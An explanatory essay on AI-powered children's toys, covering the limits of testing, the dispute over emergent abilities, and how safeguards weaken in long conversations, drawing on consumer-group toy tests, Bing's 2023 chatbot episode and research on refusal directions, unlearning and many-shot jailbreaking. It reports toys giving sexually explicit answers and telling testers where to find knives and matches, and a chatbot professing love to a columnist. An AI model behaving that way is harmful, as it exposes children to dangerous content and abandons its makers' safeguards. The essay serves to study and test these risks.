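If a reply is 20 tokens long and only three tokens are plausible at each step, a single question has 3²⁰ possible replies, or about 3.5 billion. A reviewer who read one a second without a break would need 110 years to read them all. At that speed, Hello Barbie's 8,000 lines would take a little over two hours.

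Makers of generative toys can test only a sample of the possible replies. Murray and colleagues describe the answers in their report as a sample. Such a sample can show roughly how common bad replies are, unless they are very rare, but not what the worst possible reply would be. A maker could regain assurance about the worst reply by using the language model only to choose among approved lines, but the toy would then lose most of the free conversation that makes it sell.

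### What a model learns by predicting words

Developers train a language model by giving it text and comparing its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows. They then adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of about 0.7, and 10 per cent gives about 2.3.

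This procedure has no separate step for teaching arithmetic or French, but a model can learn such skills because they help it predict text. A model that can add will better predict the last word of "seven eggs and five more make twelve" than one that cannot. Similarly, being able to translate helps with phrasebooks, and keeping track of who was in which room helps with detective stories. The training does not separate patterns that a toy maker would want from the rest, so a model can learn what people do with matches from a crime novel as well as from a kitchen safety leaflet.

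Few-shot prompting was an early sign of how much models had learned. A user writes a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model completes a new one without any change to its weights. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that developers do not explicitly include these tasks in training, and that researchers probably do not know everything a model can do with few-shot prompting. A model supplier therefore cannot give a toy company a complete list of the model's abilities.

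Suppose a company orders a toy bear that tells bedtime stories in English. The language model inside can probably also answer a grandmother in Polish, do an older brother's homework and explain how a door lock works. The company asked for none of these latent behaviours and its test plan may not cover them, though the family might well be delighted by the Polish.

Murray and colleagues reported that at least three of the four toys they bought seemed to rely partly on some version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI told them that it does not permit children under 13 to use its models, but it allows other companies to build toys on them under a policy that requires those companies to keep minors safe. OpenAI also offers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers are required to use them or whether they do so. The toy maker Mattel announced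 a partnership with OpenAI in 2025.

### Abilities that safeguards hide

A model's developer usually trains it to decline certain requests, and a toy maker adds instructions in the system prompt and perhaps a filter. Each safeguard can stop a toy from explaining how to light a match without erasing what the model learned about matches. Filters and system prompts don't change the model's weights. Training a model to refuse does, but it mainly affects which answer is most probable. The model also needs some knowledge of matches to follow a story about a campfire or to recognise that a question about them is dangerous.

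Andy Arditi and colleagues found direct evidence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that chat models can be capable of answering requests they refuse. In each of 13 chat models, they compared the internal activity for harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern that went with refusing. When they blocked this pattern, the models answered harmful requests they would otherwise have declined, and their other abilities hardly changed. When they added the pattern, the models refused harmless requests as well.

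A child cannot directly change a toy's activations as these researchers did. But an unusual question, a long conversation like those with the Kumma bear, or fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may also leave the model's tendency to refuse too weak to stop it from answering.

It is difficult to remove an ability once a model has learned it. Unlearning techniques are meant to make a model lose particular facts. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested some of them in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained the treated models on some of the targeted facts, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on others that the retraining had left out. The weights probably still held those facts, since learning one set of facts could hardly restore a separate set.

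Leaving material out of the training text works better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with text related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their filtered models resisted extensive later attempts to teach them the missing material. However, the models could still use such information when somebody put it in the prompt. A child's question could likewise give a toy's model information that was left out of its training. Most toy companies can't filter the training text anyway, because they buy a model that somebody else has already trained.

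### The dispute over emergent abilities

A toy maker can't always tell what next year's model will do by looking at this year's. In 2022, Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of examples of emergent abilities, where performance stays near the level of random guessing in smaller models and then climbs well above it in larger ones.

The smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test that included three-digit addition, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters (weights). On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

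Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how badly a forecast could go wrong. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much computation, and it scored above chance without the changes they had suggested.

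The model size at which an ability appeared was not fixed. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although two older models more than twice its size had not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason. They also noted a weakness in their evidence, since a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady improvement look like a jump.

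Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this weakness into a general explanation. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, every token has to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, then:

share of fully correct answers ≈ pᴸ

Independence is a simplification, as they acknowledge. For a ten-token answer, the formula gives these results:

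| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Between the first row and the second, the model makes three fewer errors per answer, and its score rises by 11 percentage points. Between the second and the third, it makes only 1.5 fewer errors per answer, but its score rises by 49 points. A researcher who looked only at the last column would see very little improvement followed by a sudden jump.

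Small tests make the leap look even more sudden. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will most likely score zero on a 100-question test, so researchers will record that it cannot do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored only exact answers, they saw the familiar jumps in performance as the models got larger. They then counted how many tokens in the same outputs would have to change to make each answer correct, and by this measure the models improved smoothly with size. A larger set of questions showed that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

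Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many claims of emergent abilities. Over 92 per cent of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules. The first requires an exact match, and the second gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option, so a tiny shift in probability can turn a zero into a one. The scores of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump on some tasks under the second rule, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities directly.

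"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows how scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump in ability. The paper describes small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, whose average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When only photographs reproduced to within a chosen error were counted, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire a new ability. The paper does not rule out real jumps, but concludes that some of the published ones appear to come from the scoring. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

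### Thresholds in training

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared language models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed similarly on 12 tests, whether they were large models early in training or smaller ones that had trained for longer.

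On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were school and professional examinations and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell to about 2.2. They then began to improve. A model with a loss of 2.2 typically gives the right next token a probability of about 11 per cent, and one with a loss of 2.0 gives it about 14 per cent, so scores rose above guessing after only a small gain in predicting text.

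Du and colleagues repeated the tests with smoother scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better, but a model can lower it without getting better at picking the correct answer. On a four-option question, a model that always puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5. One that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, although its answers are no more accurate. An early fall in the Brier score is therefore weak evidence that the ability was growing before the threshold.

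This is good evidence that the scoring does not create every threshold. But the figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and method, and the curve bends at the threshold, with performance climbing gradually afterwards. Du and colleagues' result also matters to makers who choose small models because they are cheap, since a small model can still have many abilities. A model with 13 billion parameters, trained on more and better text, had already beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the 57-subject examination.

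*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a more mathematical objection. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. The paper constructs a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, under any scoring method. This shows that a real threshold can exist, but the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list depend on the number of layers in this way.

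Chance is another explanation, because developers start training from random weights, and two runs with the same design and text can end differently. Rosie Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), mainly with small models that had to apply a rule to longer inputs than they had trained on. At some sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had largely learned the rule and one that had not. The share of successful runs changed gradually as the models grew.

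Suppose that successful training runs score 90 per cent and failed ones 10 per cent. If one run in ten succeeds at a certain model size, the average score is 18 per cent, and if nine in ten succeed at a larger size, it is 82 per cent. As models grow, the average can rise gradually from one to the other, although hardly any single model scores 50 per cent. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so its customers get whichever result that run produced.

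Later papers have not settled the argument. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' case for continuous measures but still reports abrupt changes with them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues' thresholds against the mirage argument, which it notes is mostly about whether anyone could have predicted the change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) continues to describe the abilities as abrupt, but asks whether an ability should count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, then calls the suddenness contested.

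The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since their findings can be true of different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many famous jumps in ability came from strict scoring and small tests, which Wei and colleagues had partly expected. Du and colleagues showed that, even on a smoother measure, some abilities remain no better than guessing for much of training. A manufacturer would most like to know whether anyone can predict a particular ability before it appears.

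### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Developers can forecast a large model's average loss well, because it falls along a regular curve as they add text, parameters and computation. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a partial success. The company predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of its computation. The prediction used a smooth measure, the average logarithm of the rate at which a model solves each problem. The report also describes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

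*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Charlie Snell and colleagues, describes a way to predict when a sudden jump in ability will come. The researchers fine-tuned small models on a task the models could not yet do from a prompt alone. The ability then appeared in smaller models than before, and the more examples they used, the smaller the models in which it appeared. They used these shifts to estimate where the jump would come without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. This is useful, but the range is smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and PaLM, which had used about eight times as much computation when it passed the Word in Context test.

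For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues collected the test results of about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying measures accounted for most of the differences between the models. Several supposedly emergent abilities rose along a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against these measures, and the researchers could extend the curve from weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform. They also used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

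Unlike Snell and colleagues' forecast, the GPT-4 forecast requires the model's own results on simpler tests, so the model must already be trained. This still suits a toy company, which only needs to know what a model will do before putting it in a toy bear. But Ruan and colleagues' method also requires a test for the ability, so somebody has to think of the ability first.

Rylan Schaeffer argued in 2023 that many jumps were predictable. In 2024, he and other colleagues examined why forecasts of test results still failed so often. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces the problem to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. A model may give the correct option steadily more probability and still choose a wrong one whose probability has grown faster. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong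 option will change.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale, and found a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. Forecasts from smaller models therefore work for some abilities over a limited range of scale, but nobody can yet reliably tell in advance which ones.

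### What a household notices

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best measure of a model may depend on what people want from it, and that they knew of no study on whether human judgement has such thresholds. Many everyday tasks do have them. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and an alarm set for the wrong hour is useless even if the minute is right.

Suppose a home assistant has to turn one spoken request into ten settings, such as lights, heating and locks. Its supplier replaces the model, and accuracy per setting rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The supplier's engineers see an ordinary improvement of 15 points, but the family sees the assistant get all ten settings right three times in five, up from about one time in nine. They will probably say that the assistant has learned to do the routine, and they will be right about the change even though accuracy per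 setting rose smoothly.

The same arithmetic applies to abilities a maker does not want a toy to have. Ten-step instructions for opening a child-proof cupboard are harmless if two steps are usually wrong. After a change of model the instructions may work, and a safety test that counted only complete, working instructions would have given little warning. Counting the correct steps would have shown the ability growing earlier. A maker needs these partial scores for early warning, and all-or-nothing scores to know what its customers will experience.

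According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a model's performance can also collapse suddenly when its weights are compressed past a certain point. Makers often compress weights, by storing them with fewer digits, so that a model can run on cheap hardware. Larger models can be compressed further before their performance collapses.

An average over many tasks can hide both gains and losses on individual tasks. Suppose a supplier tests a new model on 200 tasks, and its success rate rises from 5 to 85 per cent on one of them and stays the same on the rest. The overall average rises by only 0.4 points, so a toy maker comparing the two averages would reasonably treat the new model as a minor update. If that one task is conversation in Polish, a toy bear that could barely manage a greeting in Polish before the update can now hold a long conversation.

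## How behaviour changes during long conversations

A toy's answers can also change over one afternoon without an update. The language model's weights stay the same, but it processes the conversation so far before each reply, so its fiftieth reply depends on the 49 exchanges before it. Researchers call a gradual change of this kind drift.

Some drift is harmless or even charming, as when a child invents a word for the moon and her AI toy bear is still using it an hour later. But a conversation can also make a product stop following its maker's instructions, as Microsoft discovered within days of a launch in 2023.

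### Bing's long sessions

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. The chatbot acted as a search assistant at first, but later called itself Sydney, its internal code name, said that it loved Roose and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose acknowledged in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he had deliberately pushed it beyond ordinary searches. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed to this behaviour.

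In a review of its chatbot's first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or let users provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It also said it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for social entertainment.

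On 17 February Microsoft limited each session to five turns, each a question and its reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation from the context window. According to the company, only about 1 per cent of conversations had run to 50 messages or more, which meant that few users lost much. Microsoft raised the session limit to six turns after four days and to 30 by June.

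Microsoft did not publish failure rates for sessions of different lengths, and some odd replies came after far fewer messages than in Roose's two-hour conversation. In one early exchange, a user who asked about cinema times ended up arguing with the chatbot, which kept replying that the year was still 2022.

OpenAI, which supplied the model behind Bing's chatbot, described a similar weakness in its own ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In the statement, which Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, a chatbot might correctly recommend a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks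 its own rules. The statement contained no failure rates either, but OpenAI can see far more long conversations than any outsider and had little to gain from inventing the problem.

### Three toys in 2025

For a 2025 report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), Murray and colleagues examined whether toys have the same weakness. They bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth kept losing its internet connection. The three were FoloToy's bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3, and Curio's plush rocket Grok, which is unrelated to the xAI model of the same name. The testers set the user's age to five on Miko 3 and Grok, but Kumma had no age setting.

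Testers asked each of the three toys about sex, illegal drugs and violence, both in short conversations where they raised the subject early on and in long ones that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge these questions or refer the user to an adult, although one of them, Kumma, usually gave some information before changing the subject.

The long conversations produced much larger differences. Kumma, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and kept introducing new ones. In one conversation, this started as soon as the tester mentioned sex, after some innocent talk. In another, the tester raised several sexual subjects and asked about them more persistently.

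Grok largely kept to its limits. It would talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a tester playing a Norse warrior asked about having weapons, it refused and suggested a pretend adventure without them. However, Murray and colleagues mention a *New York Times* article in which a friend of the reporter got another Curio toy to say where to find several dangerous household objects, though only by questioning it more forcefully.

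Miko 3 remembered nothing from one prompt to the next outside its special chat mode, and only a few prompts within it, so an hour with the robot was effectively a series of very short conversations. Murray and colleagues point out that this limited memory may make the robot less engaging but leaves fewer ways for an unsuitable subject to come up. Miko 3 still had failures that did not depend on drift over a long conversation. With the age set to five, it told a tester where matches might be. It also sometimes misheard its own name as that of a violent video game.

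Some press accounts made the results sound worse than they were. Domb (2025), in *We can't let AI capture our children's minds*, wrote that three of the four toys would readily discuss sexually explicit material. Murray and colleagues report this only of Kumma, and describe stronger safeguards in the other two.

### The bunny and the panda

In a December 2025 follow-up, PIRG tested the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a plastic toy for children as young as three. The bunny needed more goading than Kumma to reach sexual subjects and took about 20 minutes, compared with Kumma's ten, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*.

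Two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 report, the Alilo bunny and a plush panda from GoLabs, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous things in the house. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) says the two toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

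R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told the Californian television station KERO that both toys started with the context that they were talking to a child but lost it in longer conversations. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Cross said that getting past them took extended questioning.

Danny Katz, who runs PIRG's Colorado branch, said in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that getting such answers from some of the toys "hasn't been that difficult". The two statements may not conflict, since Katz was also talking about inaccurate information and toys that try to keep a child from leaving. But readers can't judge how likely a child is to get such an answer without knowing how hard the testers tried, and "extended" and "hasn't been that difficult" are both vague.

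Long conversations do not inevitably wear down a toy's safeguards. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reported that the Ebloma ILY Yeti's limits on mature content generally held, though the toy suggested places to find potentially dangerous objects. In the toys that did fail, possible causes include the maker's instructions losing influence as the conversation grew, the model continuing a pattern that the conversation had set and, in the panda's case, memory bringing that pattern back.

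### How early instructions lose influence

A toy's instructions are in the system prompt, at the start of the text its model processes. To choose the next token, the model combines information from all the earlier text through a calculation called attention. It compares the current position with each earlier token to give that token a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tokens with higher scores get larger weights, but each new token in the conversation also takes a share, which leaves less for the others.

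Suppose a system prompt has 500 tokens and every exchange between child and toy adds 100. At three exchanges a minute, an hour's conversation has 180 exchanges. The middle column of the table assumes that the model gives every token equal weight. The last column assumes that, after training, the model gives each token of the system prompt seven times the weight of any other token.

| Exchanges so far | Prompt's share of attention, equal weights | Prompt's share, sevenfold weight |
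|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 33% | 78% |
| 60 (20 minutes) | 8% | 37% |
| 180 (one hour) | 3% | 16% |

A real model runs many such calculations in parallel, and some may concentrate on the instructions however long the conversation gets. A small share of the weight can also be enough for the model to follow the prompt if nothing else in the text contradicts it. The table shows only that extra weight on the instructions slows their dilution without stopping it.

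In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether chatbots follow their system prompts less closely as a conversation goes on. They gave two chatbots different system prompts and let them talk to each other. At points during the conversation, they asked one chatbot test questions to see whether it still obeyed its prompt, such as an instruction to speak a particular language. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both widely used at the time, drifted significantly from their prompts within eight rounds. The share of attention on the system prompt also fell as the conversation grew. When the researchers increased the weight given to the prompt, the model followed its instructions for longer, which is better evidence that declining attention causes the drift than the two declines alone.

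Eight rounds would take a child about three minutes. But both models are several generations old, and newer ones have had more training on long texts. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Pedro Henrique Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven more recent models in conversations of more than 100 rounds, with each model playing an assigned character. They inserted the same standard test questions at different points. As the conversations went on, each model's answers became more like the ones it gave without a character.

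This kind of drift would be bad in a toy. "Underneath these toys are chatbots meant for adults," Cross says in ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*. If the instruction to be a teddy bear for small children fades, the toy would behave more like the general-purpose model. That would fit Cross's remark that the bunny and the panda lost track of the fact that they were talking to a child, although nobody outside the companies has examined the toys' prompts.

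Two other results complicate the explanation. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues put a needed fact at different places in a long prompt. Models used it best when it was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. A system prompt comes at the beginning, one of the two best positions, though finding a fact is a different task from obeying an instruction. *Drift No More?* (2025), by Vardhan Dongre and colleagues, found that drift tended to level off rather than keep growing throughout the conversation, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

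A toy maker can add such a reminder by repeating the main instructions just before each new question. This uses a few hundred extra tokens per reply, and the child never hears the repeated text. It also puts the instructions in both of the places Liu and colleagues found to work best.

Instructions can also disappear completely. If a conversation outgrows the context window, the toy's software has to leave something out, and badly written software might drop the oldest text, including the system prompt. This probably didn't happen to Kumma, because GPT-4o's window holds 128,000 tokens and an hour's conversation at the rate in the table uses about 18,000. However, FoloToy's software could have sent the model much less text than the window can hold.

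### How a conversation sets a pattern

Training teaches a language model to continue the patterns in a text. If a recipe has listed five ingredients, for example, the model will probably list a sixth. Jin Xu and colleagues found an extreme form of this in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). The more often a sentence had appeared in the text, the more likely the model was to repeat it, so repetition became harder to stop once it had started.

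Unsafe answers can build up in a similar way. Cem Anil and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that the more unsafe answers a model's context contained, the more likely it was to give another, and that the increase followed a regular curve. In a toy, most of those examples would have to come from the toy's own earlier replies, which stay in its context. A slightly unsuitable reply therefore makes another unsuitable reply a little more likely.

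On this explanation, a toy's behaviour depends on the subject of the conversation, so half an hour on dinosaurs should make it more likely to keep talking about them. If fading instructions were the cause, half an hour on any subject would weaken the system prompt's influence. Kumma's behaviour fits the subject-based explanation fairly well, because it escalated once a sexual subject had come up, and each of its replies supplied material for the next.

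Microsoft said that Bing's chatbot copied its users' tone, which is one way behaviour can change during a long conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, examines ordinary mistakes rather than unsafe answers. They gave 15 models tasks such as writing a short program, either complete in one message or in pieces over several turns. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39 per cent lower when the information arrived in pieces.

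Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. Performance then came close to the level for the complete task, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models tended to guess at a solution before they had received all the information, and then to rely on that guess even after later messages contradicted it. Performance fell even when a task was split over only two turns, so an early mistake can do lasting damage even in a short conversation.

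One study found that in long conversations, models' better runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. This makes AI toys harder to test, because two testers could have nearly the same conversation with the same model and get opposite results.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues examined what happens inside models as their behaviour changes during long conversations. They had three openly available models play 275 characters and recorded the internal activity that went with each. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train chat models to be. Roles such as consultant were at one end of this scale, and stranger figures such as ghosts were at the other. The researchers could then measure a model's position on the scale after each turn of a conversation.

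In simulated conversations, requests for help with programming kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with an emotionally vulnerable user, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the models away from it. The further they moved, the more prone they were to harmful or bizarre replies. When the researchers prevented the internal activity from leaving its usual range, the models produced fewer such replies. This suggests that the movement helps to cause them.

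The user's latest message predicted a model's position well. Length alone did not push models away, since the programming conversations were long too, which again suggests that content matters. This is a concern for toy makers, because a child is more likely to tell a toy bear that she feels lonely, or ask whether it is alive, than to ask it for help with a program. However, Lu and colleagues did not test toys or children, and they used another language model to play the users.

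Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned models a character and saw them drift towards their default behaviour as the character faded. Lu and colleagues started with models acting as ordinary assistants and saw them drift away from that default. The different starting points explain the different results. The model in a talking bear could do both in turn, first losing its instructions to be a bear and then some of the default assistant's restraint.

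### What memory brings back

Switching off a toy without persistent memory erases the conversation and any drift in its behaviour. Cross told KERO that the GoLabs panda, unlike the other toys in the test, could resume a conversation even a month later. Once its safeguards had deteriorated, turning it off and on again did not restore them.

A toy with persistent memory can start a new conversation with text saved from an earlier one, or a summary of it, already in its context window. If that text includes unsuitable replies, the model starts with the old pattern in place. The panda's behaviour after the restart was acquired, because it depended on saved text that a new panda would not have had. The bunny's was latent, since any new bunny might behave the same way in the same conversation.

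A summary could be as bad as a full transcript, or worse. Suppose a curious aunt questions the toy about adult subjects for half an hour, and the software saves the note "user prefers frank answers". The note doesn't record that the user was the aunt, so when a four-year-old picks up the panda the next morning, the model applies the note to the child. Cross raised the same possibility, that a younger child could inherit context left by an adult or older sibling. KERO does not report what the panda stores.

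Shomik Jain and colleagues studied memory in chatbots for adults in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without this material. Models were often more inclined to agree with the user when they had it, and the largest increases came from short profiles of the kind that a memory feature stores. Some models also became more agreeable when the added conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user. These results give some support to both explanations, since the stored information about a person matters, but extra text also affects some models whatever its content.

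### Rising risk and mere exposure

A toy can fail more often in long conversations even if it does not drift at all. A longer conversation contains more replies, and each is another chance for something to go wrong. If every exchange has the same probability p of a bad reply, and the exchanges are independent, then:

chance of at least one bad reply in n exchanges = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the toy's replies has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 per cent over 10 exchanges and 39 per cent over 500. The toy itself does not get worse during the conversation, but the chance rises because the family receives more replies.

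The next table compares this toy with one that does drift. The drifting toy's risk starts at 0.002 per cent in the first exchange and rises by 0.002 percentage points with each further exchange, reaching 0.2 per cent at the hundredth and 1 per cent at the five-hundredth.

| Length of conversation | At least one bad reply, constant risk | At least one bad reply, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exchanges | 1.0% | 0.1% |
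| 100 exchanges | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 500 exchanges | 39% | 92% |

Someone who tested both toys only in 100-exchange conversations, and recorded only whether each conversation contained a bad reply, could not tell them apart. The toys differ in when bad replies come. The last ten exchanges are about 17 times as dangerous as the first ten for the toy with rising risk, and equally dangerous for the toy with constant risk.

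Makers need different fixes for the two cases, because resetting the conversation helps only if the risk rises as it goes on. Suppose the family's 500 exchanges take place in 50 separate conversations of ten, and the toy starts afresh each time. For the toy with constant risk, the chance of at least one bad reply is still 39 per cent. For the drifting toy, it falls from 92 to about 5 per cent. Microsoft's five-turn limit made sense only if the risk in Bing's sessions was rising. The Turkish company Elaves relies on the same assumption with Sunny, a language-learning toy. One of its managers told AFP, in the article carried by Newsmax, that the toy's conversations would have a time limit and reset regularly "to prevent drifting, confusion, or overuse".

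Persistent memory can prevent such a reset. If the software reloads a conversation of fifty exchanges at the start of a new one, the next exchange carries the same risk as if the conversation had never stopped, even if the child has slept in between. This seems to have happened when the panda restarted.

A risk that stays constant during a conversation is still a concern. If 10,000 children each have 50 exchanges a day with a toy whose risk is 0.1 per cent per exchange, they will hear about 500 bad replies a day in total. A limit on turns per conversation will reduce that number only if the children talk less overall. The formula also assumes that bad replies occur independently, which is too simple. They probably cluster in certain households and on certain subjects, so most children would hear fewer than the average and a few would hear many more.

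### What the toy tests can tell apart

PIRG's tests cannot cleanly separate a risk that rises during a conversation from the greater exposure that comes with a longer one, mainly because the questions changed as the conversations went on. In the 2025 tests, the most explicit answers from Kumma, a toy bear running GPT-4o, came in long conversations, but in at least one of these the tester also asked more persistently. GPT-4o might have answered the same question in the first minute, but nobody seems to have tried asking it at the start of a conversation.

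The times of 20 minutes for the bunny and 30 to 40 for the panda do not prove that the toys became more likely to fail as conversations went on. A toy with a constant risk of failure would also fail eventually. If its first failure came after 20 minutes on average, a quarter of conversations would fail within six minutes and another quarter would last longer than 28. A single observed time of 20 minutes fits a constant risk as well as a gradual weakening. The bunny took about 20 minutes in both years' tests, but testers who work towards the difficult subjects at a similar pace would get similar times from any toy.

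Random variation can mislead testers about the effect of a long conversation. If a product refuses a request in the third minute and answers it in the twenty-fifth, the length of the conversation may not be the reason, because a second attempt in the third minute might have worked too. Random variation may also explain why the Alilo bunny gave WSB-TV two different answers about matches.

Some of the evidence does favour rising risk. Cross, who was there, described a change over time: the toys at first recognised that they were addressing a child and later did not. The panda's restart is stronger evidence. If the risk were constant, a toy that had just failed would be no more likely than a new one to fail again, so the panda should have gone back to refusing most of the time. According to Cross, it did not. But KERO did not report how many times the testers restarted it, or whether they put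 the same questions to a panda with an empty memory. OpenAI's statement and the laboratory studies of drift make rising risk plausible in these toys, but they are not measurements of the toys themselves.

PIRG tested whether the toys could produce such content at all, and a few determined adults with a few toys are enough to find that out. The tests are much weaker evidence of what children hear. PIRG tested three toys in 2025 and seven in 2026, a small, non-random sample of the market. Adults also choose different words from a five-year-old, as Murray and colleagues concede, and stay on a subject for longer. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* adds a similar caution about another toy, a plush cat that described historical atrocities to adult researchers. No one has verified that it did so to a three-year-old.

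The same article mentions a larger set of tests by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families. Its Youth AI Safety Institute put more than 600 prompts to five toys, and all five failed its safety checks. At about 120 prompts per toy, these tests give a better idea of how widespread failures are, but they would help measure drift only if the testers had also recorded where in a conversation each prompt came.

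A test for drift would ask the toy the same question at the start of a conversation, after half an hour of harmless talk, and after half an hour of talk that moves closer to the toy's limits. If the toy failed equally often in all three cases, length would matter only because longer conversations give it more chances to fail. If it failed more often after harmless talk, the likelier cause would be that its instructions lose influence as the conversation goes on. If failures rose only after talk that approached the limits, the likelier cause would be the pattern of the conversation itself. Testers would have to clear the toy's memory before each attempt and repeat the whole procedure many times.

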